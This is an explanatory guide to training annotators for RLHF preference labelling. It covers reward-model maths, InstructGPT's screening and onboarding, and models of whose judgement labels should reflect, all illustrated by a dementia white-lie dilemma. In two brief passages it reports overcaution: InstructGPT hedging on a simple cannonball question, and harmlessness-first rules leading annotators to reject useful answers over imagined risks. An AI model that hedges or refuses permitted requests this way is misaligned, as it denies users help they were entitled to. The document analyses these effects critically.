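# Training Human Annotators for RLHF Preference Labelling with Theory and Worked Dilemmas

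## What preference labels are and what annotators are taught

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their answers. A developer pays annotators to compare answers to the same prompt and uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. It also relies on the fact that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert treats this observation as a core intuition behind RLHF in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method.

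### From a preference pair to a changed model

An annotator reads a preference pair, which is one prompt with two candidate responses, and gives it a preference label recording which response is better. Some interfaces also let the annotator enter a tie or mark how strong the preference is.

An invented pair shows how hard the choice can be. A woman writes to a chatbot: "My dad has dementia and keeps asking where Mum is. She died two years ago. Give me something to say so he thinks she's at the shops." Response A gives her a line: "Mum's at the shops, Dad. She'll be a while yet. Shall we have a cup of tea?" Response B leaves out the lie: "I'd rather not write that she's at the shops, but you can comfort him without it. Try: 'You're thinking about Mum. I love hearing about her. How did you two meet?'"

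Both responses are short, fluent and kind. An annotator who thinks the daughter knows best what her father can bear will pick A, while one who thinks an AI model should not write a script for deceiving a confused man will pick B. Either way, the dataset records one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, usually without the annotator's reasons. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that a response was better than the alternative shown, so both responses in a pair may be wrong. Even when annotators rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers have often reduced the rating to a binary choice before training the reward model.

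To turn these choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If a is the score of response A and b the score of response B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the reward model gives Response A a score of 1.2 and Response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 1 / 1.449 ≈ 0.69, so the formula predicts a 69% chance that an annotator prefers Response A, the comforting lie. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result because only the difference matters.

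Training keeps the labels fixed and adjusts the reward model's scores to make those labels more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, so the less probable label changes the scores more. If many annotators label the pair and 69% of them choose A, the total penalty is smallest when the gap between the scores is 0.8, so the gap comes to reflect how the annotators were split.

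Random labelling mistakes pull the split in labels between two responses towards fifty-fifty and shrink the gap between their scores, but with enough labels the better response still scores higher. A mistake that most annotators share, such as favouring the longer answer whatever it contains, shifts the scores themselves, and collecting more labels from the same people does not correct it.

In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The approximation is rough because a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the effects of the interface (Lambert, *Lecture 8*). For the dementia pair, that number combines kindness to the father, obedience to the daughter and candour.

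In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Annotators need not see any of these answers. If they consistently preferred responses like A, the chatbot may become more likely to script white lies in response to prompts that no annotator read.

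### What counts as training

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) defines training as practice at the labelling task before the main work starts, with interactive feedback in which annotators find out what they got right or wrong, or can ask questions. It puts documents and videos with definitions and examples in a separate category, formal instructions. Under these definitions, a guideline that tells annotators to prefer truthful responses is an instruction, and training begins when someone discusses an annotator's choice on the dementia pair with them.

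By this standard, little annotator training is described in published research. Geiger and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 machine learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across the biomedical, physical and social sciences. In 45 of them, the researchers had apparently produced their own human labels. Only seven of the 45 (15.6%) gave any details of how the annotators were trained, while 21 described written instructions with definitions or examples. The papers dealt with classifiers in medicine, linguistics and other fields, not RLHF, so the figure is only indirect evidence about preference labelling. It also covers only what was reported, and a team may train its annotators well without mentioning it.

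Geiger and colleagues do describe how they trained the labellers for their own survey. Student assistants spent the first four weeks learning the concepts and the questions, and labelled and discussed 40 practice papers. After this training, but before discussing their answers, the students who gave a definite answer all agreed only 48% of the time, averaged over the questions. Most disagreements arose because one student had found a passage that another had missed. Differing interpretations of the same passage were less common, especially after the first few weeks. Slower reading helps annotators avoid missing passages, but they need a shared standard to resolve differences in interpretation. The dementia pair contains hardly anything to overlook, so nearly all of the difficulty is in interpreting it.

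### The InstructGPT programme

The classic example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It kept the team small so that researchers could talk closely with contractors who did the work full time.

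Candidates first went through a screening process with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive material (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on) in a set of prompts and completions, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several model responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
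- They stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group and used this question to assemble a team with broad coverage.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. The first two parts tested whether candidates already agreed with OpenAI's researchers, so this kind of screen selects for a shared outlook before any teaching begins.

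For each prompt, the annotators who passed saw four to nine responses. They rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the whole set, with ties encouraged. A ranking of four responses yields 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so about 33,000 training prompts produced several times that number of pairs. Most comparisons were labelled by only one annotator each because of cost.

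OpenAI taught annotators through an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task, and a shared chat room where researchers answered questions about edge cases throughout the project. The onboarding is training in Geiger's sense, and the chat room continued the same kind of exchange during the main work. OpenAI also changed the instructions, dropping an early question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because it required too much guesswork about how someone might later use the text.

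The most consequential change was to annotators' priorities. They were to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under the training rule, Response A is fairly easy to prefer in the dementia pair because it does what the daughter asked. The evaluation rule is harder to apply. Annotators were to favour the more truthful and harmless output in most cases. The exception was when the other output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a "high stakes" field such as therapy or medical advice. It is unclear whether a daughter's request about her father's dementia counts as medical advice. The instructions also describe a truthful output as one that does not mislead the user, and the user here is the daughter, who knows that her mother is dead. Two conscientious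 annotators could therefore follow the same instructions and defend opposite labels.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points). A second group, which came from the same vendors but took no screening test and labelled no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3). Two annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time, which is why measures such as kappa correct for chance. Ouyang and colleagues call their rates quite high for such a complex task. The rates are similar to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

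The unscreened group had the higher agreement figure, so the comparison does not support the idea that a screening test raises agreement. It does not show that screening did harm either, since the two groups may have labelled different material, and OpenAI had chosen its annotators for sensitivity to difficult content, not for uniformity. OpenAI also did not test the programme without the onboarding, the chat room or the detailed instructions, so the published results do not show what each contributed. Ouyang and colleagues asked for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and, through them, the model.

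The reward model was nearly as accurate as disagreement among humans allows. When the annotators were split into five groups, reward models trained on four groups predicted those annotators' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. The programme worked by its own standard, since annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

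The teaching probably also had at least one side effect, which was that InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or openness about uncertainty. Annotators may then have favoured hedged answers in general, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This explanation is untested, but it shows how a sentence in the guidelines could affect the behaviour of a finished model.

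Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflected the preferences of a particular group of annotators, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions. The decision about whose judgement annotators should apply comes before any training.

### What has changed by 2026

The workforce has become more specialised. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers that recruit coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models, sometimes for more than $150 an hour. One of these brokers, Mercor, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages roughly $130 per contractor per day and covers many kinds of training data besides preference labels.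 Specialists bring knowledge of a subject, but not necessarily practice at comparing responses. The project behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, drew about 40% of its annotators from its own researchers and trained specialists, and still required all of them to complete a calibration phase.

One alternative to preference labels is the rubric, a list of written criteria against which a person or a model scores a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that rubrics make visible the separate qualities that a single reward score hides, though models can learn to exploit the wording of the criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check of an answer exists. It adds that direct comparisons of the two in expert fields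 have been scarce, because hardly anyone had collected both from the same experts on the same tasks. Rubrics still require trained judgement, because somebody must decide, for example, whether the rubric for the dementia prompt awards a point for candour.

The other competitor is AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because this alternative exists and human data is expensive, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that build them. Teams that buy human labels often work to a tight schedule. In Lambert's example, a contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks serve as further calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches, so annotators do some of their learning on data the buyer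 has already paid for.

Very little about preference labelling is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, though Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Companies normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents a large collection of preferences from 3,603 annotators in five countries, but its instructions asked for individual opinions rather than judgments against a shared standard. Much of the usable evidence on how to train annotators therefore comes from other rating work, such as clinical examining, grant review and crowdsourcing, and how far it applies to preference labelling has to be judged case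 by case.

### The stages of a training programme

In a full programme, the team first decides whose judgement the labels should express and records that decision in written guidelines. It then recruits annotators, often using a sample task. Trainers teach the new annotators about common errors of judgement and how to check facts, work through dilemmas with them, and give feedback on practice pairs. A qualification test comes before paid production. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators had to reach at least 80% agreement with labels fixed in advance and then pass a debrief with the lead annotator. During production, the team needs a procedure for contested cases, a way to measure whether the labels have improved, and regular checks that standards have not drifted.

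## Deciding whose judgement annotators should apply

To correct an annotator's choice on the dementia pair, a trainer has to know what would make that choice wrong. It might be wrong because the company building the chatbot would have chosen differently, because the chosen response would upset the father, or because most families would object to that response. A response can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a team has to pick its standard before it writes guidelines or recruits annotators.

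If the team doesn't decide whose judgement annotators should apply, whoever happens to do the labelling will decide. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 preference pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs on which each group is unanimous tend to be easy. Hiring experts did not produce a single answer either, since the two experts on a pair disagreed about half the time.

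Jha got the same ranking of six AI models from each group's labels. But reward models learn from individual pairs, and Jha suspects that the differences between the groups' labels carry over to them. Jha has not tested this.

### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons why a developer might let an annotator's label count.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every pair. Annotators choose the response they think the designers would choose, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. OpenAI screened InstructGPT annotators for agreement with its researchers, which fits this model.

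In the evidence model, annotators provide information that the designers lack. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A designer who disagrees with these annotators has a reason to reconsider.

In the authority model, annotators' labels bind the designers because the annotators are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to let them decide. The annotators don't have to be experts, and the designers don't have to find their choice convincing. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

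The roles lead to different choices at every stage of a labelling project:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to test annotators | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Designers' gold items; agreement | One label per pair; dissent counts as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement, as a sign that annotators are converging on the facts | Usually one label per pair |
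| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither agreement nor designers' gold items | The share of annotators on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither agreement nor designers' gold items | A rule that people can accept as fair, often majority vote |

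Extension and evidence are compatible if company policy is to follow the medical evidence, in which case the company should recruit people who know medicine. Evidence and authority can also be compatible, as in a jury. Its verdict carries weight both because the jurors may well be right and because a court picked them at random.

Coyne considers authority and extension incompatible because a company cannot present its annotators as representatives of the public if it selects them for agreement with its staff, calibrates them with worked examples and overrules them when they deviate. Worked dilemmas, one of the main tools for teaching a shared standard, are therefore unsuitable wherever annotators are supposed to hold authority.

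Real projects often mix the roles by accident. The project behind Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne points out that it also ran a chat channel about hard cases, which mixed the researchers' judgement with the crowdworkers' own. InstructGPT's general instruction did not specify whether annotators should use the company's sense of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", their own or the public's. Coyne suggests that such gaps partly explain why agreement in RLHF projects is often low. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

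### Teaching one standard or collecting many beliefs

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a simpler distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Prescriptive annotation trains annotators to apply one belief, set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own beliefs and treats the dataset as a kind of survey. They do not rank the two, but they criticise datasets designed for neither, which contain no consistent standard and no usable picture of what people believe.

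They tested the difference on hate speech. Sixty British crowdworkers, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

- The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful.
- The prescriptive group answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed guidelines and a request to set their own feelings aside.
- The control group answered the question about criteria with only a one-sentence definition to go on.

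| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Chance agreement in the descriptive group, calculated from the table, was about 67%, so these annotators exceeded chance by only six or seven percentage points. The prescriptive group exceeded it by about 22 points.

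The control group's results are the most useful for planning a training programme. Annotators given a short definition were no more consistent than those asked for their personal opinion, and disagreements within both groups were about much the same posts. Annotators with brief instructions seem to fall back on their own views even when the question mentions criteria. The control group's prompt also did not ask annotators to set their feelings aside, so the guidelines may not account for all of the improvement in consistency.

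The gap would probably be a different size in preference labelling. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts that had divided earlier annotators, and balanced each group by gender to encourage disagreement. Answering a yes-or-no question about one tweet is also simpler than comparing two long answers. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so the prescriptive group may have misread some of the guidelines in the same way.

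Prescriptive annotation suits extension, while descriptive annotation suits authority. Descriptive annotation also suits evidence about community views when the annotators are a sample of that community. Neither approach suits evidence about facts well, because annotators should use their own knowledge but can still be wrong.

### When agreement is the wrong goal

Under extension, annotators are meant to apply the designers' view, so two annotators who both do this correctly will agree. Disagreement shows that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and trainers are right to reduce it. High agreement does not prove that annotators are applying the designers' view correctly, since they can all get it wrong in the same way.

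When votes are used as evidence about facts, the danger is that training makes annotators copy one another. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of being right about which response would leave the father calmer, and they judge independently. Each vote for Response A then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the two responses start out equally likely to be better and all ten annotators vote for A, the odds become 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1, a probability of about 98% that A would leave him calmer.

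Now suppose that a trainer, who is also right 60% of the time, has taught all ten annotators to give the trainer's answer. The ten votes contain only one person's judgement, so the probability that they are right is 60%. Both datasets show ten identical labels, so nobody can tell from the labels alone which dataset deserves more trust.

If the team collects labels as evidence of a community's views, disagreement among annotators is part of what it wants to measure. Suppose 60% of carers would accept the comforting lie. A course that persuades every annotator to accept it would change the result from 60% to 100%, which is false. If the team instead uses annotators' judgements because they have the authority to decide, such a course lets the company decide for them.

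Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation in *The Consensus Trap* and argue that high agreement scores require teams to eliminate dissenting annotators or labels. This is too strong as a general rule, because agreement also rises when annotators stop overlooking passages, the main source of disagreement in Geiger's survey. But a team that must reach a target score can do so by dismissing dissenters, and the score will not show whether it did. Munir and colleagues also describe workers who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because they fear not being paid. Working out what the client wants is the annotator's job under extension, but in the other roles the guess replaces the information the team is paying for.

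Saving every annotator's label does not fully solve the problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling legitimate disagreement determines which interpretations reach a reward model, and that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. When *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) instead modelled each annotator separately on posts near the border between hateful and merely offensive, the gap in agreement between those posts and others widened. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that methods for predicting individual annotators work better for people whose opinions are popular, and that having more labels from a person was not associated with significantly better predictions.

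The same study advises dataset creators who want accurate predictions to use guidelines to increase agreement. This advice is sound under extension, but in a survey of opinions it would make people easier to predict by removing some of the differences the survey was meant to record.

### The dementia pair in each role

Suppose ten annotators label the dementia pair. Six prefer Response A, the comforting lie, and four prefer Response B.

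Under extension, annotators choose the response the company would want. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should not tell even white lies. A trainee might reject Response A for that reason, but a trainer could explain that the rule covers only what Claude itself asserts. Whether Claude may help a user deceive someone else depends on the possible harm and on the company's broader values. The correction removes one argument for Response B, but it doesn't make A the right answer, because the trainee still has to judge whether the lie would harm the father. The 6 to 4 split means that some annotators have misunderstood the standard or that the guidelines do not cover the case. The designers can decide which response is right, and they may agree with the four annotators in the minority.

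If annotators supply evidence about facts, the trainer could ask which response is likely to leave the father less distressed. The best recruits would be people with experience of dementia care. A trainer may correct someone who believes that reminding him of the death would do no harm, because *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* notes that the truth about a dead relative can cause major distress. Response B steers him towards talking about his wife without telling him that she is dead, so annotators must still judge whether that calms him as well as the lie does. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, a two-vote lead for Response A multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5² = 2.25, giving it a 69% chance of being better. The trainer should respond to such weak evidence by finding more knowledgeable annotators or better research.

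If the team wants evidence about community views, it first has to name the community, which might be carers, people with dementia or the general public. Annotators could then say whether they find Response A acceptable, or predict whether most people in that community would.

*To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) explored such views in focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, but they considered a "white lie" acceptable in certain circumstances. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites earlier work in which more than 90% of carers occasionally lied to the person they cared for. However, what carers do under pressure is a poor guide to what they approve of, and people who accept a carer's lie may not accept one written by a chatbot.

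A trainer may correct an annotator who misreads the task by thinking the chatbot is talking to the father directly. The trainer should not try to change the views of annotators who are giving their own, but can show survey results to those who are predicting other people's. If ten randomly chosen carers give their own views and split 6 to 4, that suggests about 60% of carers accept the lie, but the true share could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. The team needs a larger sample, and it should record the percentage instead of declaring A the winner.

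Under the authority model, annotators decide whether a chatbot should be allowed to write this line for the daughter. A trainer can explain the decision, supply balanced information and check that everyone has understood both responses, but should not tell annotators which answer is right. If the company announced majority rule beforehand, Response A wins 6 to 4. The four in the minority made no mistake, so nobody should retrain them or drop them from the pool. Ten people are far too few to represent the public, and even a large group would need safeguards for minorities who lose every vote.

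### Splitting the judgement into dimensions

A single preference label on the dementia pair combines several of these questions. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators' role that suits each. Extension can suit style, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from people who know the facts, and offensiveness calls for evidence about community standards. Coyne favours authority for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. For the dementia pair, the company could set the tone, dementia specialists could judge the likely distress, and a representative panel could decide whether chatbots may script lies to vulnerable people.

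Asking about helpfulness and safety separately seems to make labelling more consistent. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, but only 61.65% when one label covered both. In quality checks on a tenth of the data, the approval rate was at least 90% with separate labels and below 80% with a combined one. These measures suit extension, where annotators apply the designers' judgement, but they do not show that separate labels capture the public's view any better.

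One objection is that annotators will not keep the dimensions separate. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as were text-based measures of the qualities people had said they valued. An annotator asked to judge only accuracy may still favour the longer answer, so annotators need training to resist such influences on each question.

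A verdict put together from separate answers may also differ from the one people would give directly. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules such as a pet code for an apartment building. One group of participants judged only the facts, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers used those answers to work out whether the dog broke the rule. A second group saw the rule and judged directly whether the dog broke it. Across four settings, with 20 people per group judging each of 2,000 items, the shares who found a violation differed by about 10 to 20 percentage points on average. People were less likely to find a violation when they knew they were judging one. Telling the first group what the judgement was for did not remove the difference.

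These were simple rules about pictures and short texts, but the finding gives teams a reason to collect an overall preference as well as the separate labels. If the overall preference often conflicts with the combined labels, the method of combining them probably does not match how people judge the whole.

Someone also has to decide how much each part counts, because better labels for the parts don't determine their weights. Suppose Response A leads by 0.6 on comfort and Response B leads by 0.4 on candour. If comfort has weight w and candour has weight 1 − w, Response A wins when 0.6w > 0.4(1 − w), which is when w is above 0.4.

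Such conflicts are fairly common. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to the response pairs in two safety datasets, and the principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. Where at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, human labels went against the principles 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. The human annotators had not worked from this list, and GPT-4o may have misapplied it, so these figures do not measure annotator error.

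Coyne concedes the weighting problem but replies that every method has it. Even a single overall label depends on weights, which each annotator chooses without stating them. The reply is fair, and it means that a team must also decide who sets the weights. For the dementia pair, the designers could decide how much weight candour gets or leave that to a representative panel.

### A company still assigns the roles

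A more political objection is that the company decides who gets which role, writes the questions and can change the arrangement later. Coyne answers that institutions can give away power, as governments do when they create independent agencies. The comparison works only if the company does not interfere afterwards.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which the company consulted the public but kept the final decision. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to sensitive prompts by their own preferences. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. Where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI drafted possible changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred others and declined others on grounds of principle or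 feasibility.

The participants' choices informed OpenAI but did not bind it, so in Coyne's terms they were evidence about public preferences. OpenAI had also picked the prompts, and participants did not weigh one principle against another. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. It also had reasons to keep the decision for itself, including risks such as mass manipulation that a person ranking four answers cannot see.

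The objection therefore holds against most claims that annotators represent the public, but not against extension, which openly leaves responsibility with the company. Coyne warns of a kind of responsibility laundering, in which a developer presents its labels as the public's verdict while keeping control of the result. A developer that intends to give annotators authority can guard against this by stating, before it sees any labels, which questions they will decide and what it will do if it dislikes their answers.

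## Writing the labelling guidelines

Guidelines explain what makes one response better than another. They can be short if annotators are giving their own views, because they only have to explain the task without suggesting an answer. But if annotators are applying the designers' judgement, the guidelines have to convey it to people who have probably never met the designers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a write-up of a tutorial at a 2023 machine learning conference, recommends that guidelines include the goal of the task, an overview of the interface, the required actions, examples of good and bad answers, advice on rare cases and reference materials. Most of this is routine, but it is difficult to define what makes one answer better than another.

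### Naming the criteria

*Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from the data broker Mercor, has three criteria. A helpful output follows the instructions and helps solve the task. An accurate output contains correct information, doesn't mislead the user and includes everything relevant. A harmless output does no physical, mental or social harm to people.

These short definitions count completeness as part of accuracy, so an annotator could rank a short, correct answer below a longer one that contains a mistake. The definitions also require annotators to rule out every sort of harm, which takes the kind of guesswork that led OpenAI to drop a question from InstructGPT's instructions.

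DeepMind used much narrower rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with evidence from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided "helpful", "correct" and "harmless" into 23 rules, one of which forbids threatening statements. They avoided umbrella terms such as "toxicity" because earlier work had argued that these can be ambiguous. Each rule was short and made sense without the others. An annotator saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, then recorded whether Sparrow did.

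Narrow rules are easier to check, but they cover only the problems someone anticipated. Glaese and colleagues therefore also asked annotators which of several responses was best overall, and trained separate reward models on the preferences and the rule judgements.

Criteria work best when they refer to something an annotator can see in the response or look up. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) broke a safety policy into statements such as "Response contains a short apology" and observed that language models judged single statements more accurately than they rated a response against a whole policy. People may have the same difficulty with a long policy, but the paper did not test that.

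### Deciding which criterion wins

Mercor tells annotators to rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. Read strictly, this means annotators consider accuracy only when two responses are equally helpful, and harmlessness only when they are also equally accurate. A slightly more helpful response would therefore beat a much safer one. If annotators see a difference in helpfulness in 80% of pairs and a difference in accuracy in half of the rest, they would use harmlessness to decide at most 10% of pairs.

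*Aya Model* (2024), a paper on an open multilingual language model, also puts the task first but uses it as a pass-or-fail test. If both responses fulfil the task, annotators compare grammar and then whether the text makes sense. Personal preference can play a part once both responses satisfy the other criteria. A pass-or-fail test leaves more pairs for the later criteria to decide, because two responses can both pass without being equally good.

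Like InstructGPT's training rule, both orders favour Response A in the dementia pair. They make labelling quick and probably consistent, but they are right only if the designers want the daughter's request to outweigh candour. Putting harmlessness first instead can lead annotators to reject a useful answer over a small or imagined risk. A more workable rule lists a few serious harms that disqualify a response and lets annotators weigh everything else together, with examples of how much each criterion should count.

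OpenAI intended its *Model Spec* (first draft, 2024) partly as guidelines for data labellers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary, objects that the draft did not rank its objectives. It proposes a hierarchy in which the model helps the developer and user as long as this does not harm humanity or reflect poorly on OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's goals can conflict and refers the model to a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says this chain includes the Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, quotes the Spec's principle that a developer's message takes precedence over a conflicting one from a user. A chain of command works well when two people want different things. The dementia prompt contains only the daughter's request, so annotators would still need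 a rule about helping a user deceive someone else.

The wording of the question matters too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response, and another in which they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic's researchers came to believe that this difference made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because choosing the worse response explores bad behaviour thoroughly but probably teaches the model little about good behaviour. They recommended that other teams mainly ask for the better response.

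### Allowing ties and degrees of preference

A forced choice gives every pair a label that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, and it stops annotators from using ties to avoid difficult decisions. But when two responses are equally good, annotators have to choose on some other basis, which may be a shared bias such as favouring longer responses.

A tie option avoids this. The developer can count a tie as half a vote for each response. If the reward model's scores differ by 0.8, the penalty for a tie is the average of 0.37 and 1.17, which is 0.77. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69. Training reduces the penalty, so it pulls the scores together. Annotators may choose a tie because both responses are good, because both are unacceptable or because they can't judge the subject, so the interface should offer a separate option for each.

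A scale of strength provides more information, provided the developer uses it. One way is to subtract a margin m from the difference between the scores, which changes the formula to

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − m))

If an annotator strongly prefers Response A and the margin is 1, a score difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.80. Without the margin, the penalty would be 0.37. The larger penalty makes training push the scores further apart. Anthropic's researchers used their scale more simply, discarding comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighting the rest equally. This removes many near-random choices, but the reward model then gets no examples of responses that annotators considered about equally good.

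Annotators also use scales differently from one another, so each level needs a definition. Mu and colleagues give a simplified example for requests that a model should refuse. A refusal with a short apology scores 7 and loses a point for each flaw, such as judgemental language, while any response with disallowed content scores 1. For a preference pair, "much better" could mean that the annotator would send one response to the user but not the other. Three levels are probably enough, because developers often reduce the scale to a binary choice.

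Trainers can use the strength ratings even if the reward model does not. When annotators split evenly and all report weak preferences, the responses are probably close in quality. An even split with strong preferences on both sides suggests that annotators interpret the guidelines in two different ways.

### Asking for written reasons

Two annotators might both prefer Response B in the dementia pair. One believes the guidelines forbid writing a lie for a user. The other expects the lie to fail, because the father might go to the shops to look for his wife. Their labels are identical, so only written reasons would reveal that the first annotator may need a clearer rule about deception and that the second has noticed a practical problem the designers may have missed.

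Mercor asks annotators to explain every ranking and describe any trade-offs they made, such as choosing a more accurate response that might do some harm. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset also includes written justifications with its preferences.

The main drawback of asking annotators for written reasons is the time it takes, and standard reward model training ignores the text. Having to give reasons may also change annotators' choices by drawing their attention to qualities that are easy to describe. Anthropic's researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and annotators who must defend every choice may stop trusting those intuitions. A good compromise is to require reasons for every pair during the pilot, and later only for a random sample and for pairs that annotators find difficult.

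### Short and long guidelines in practice

Anthropic's 2022 guidelines were deliberately loose. The researchers wanted to test training techniques, not to define "helpful" and "harmless". They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would give roughly as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

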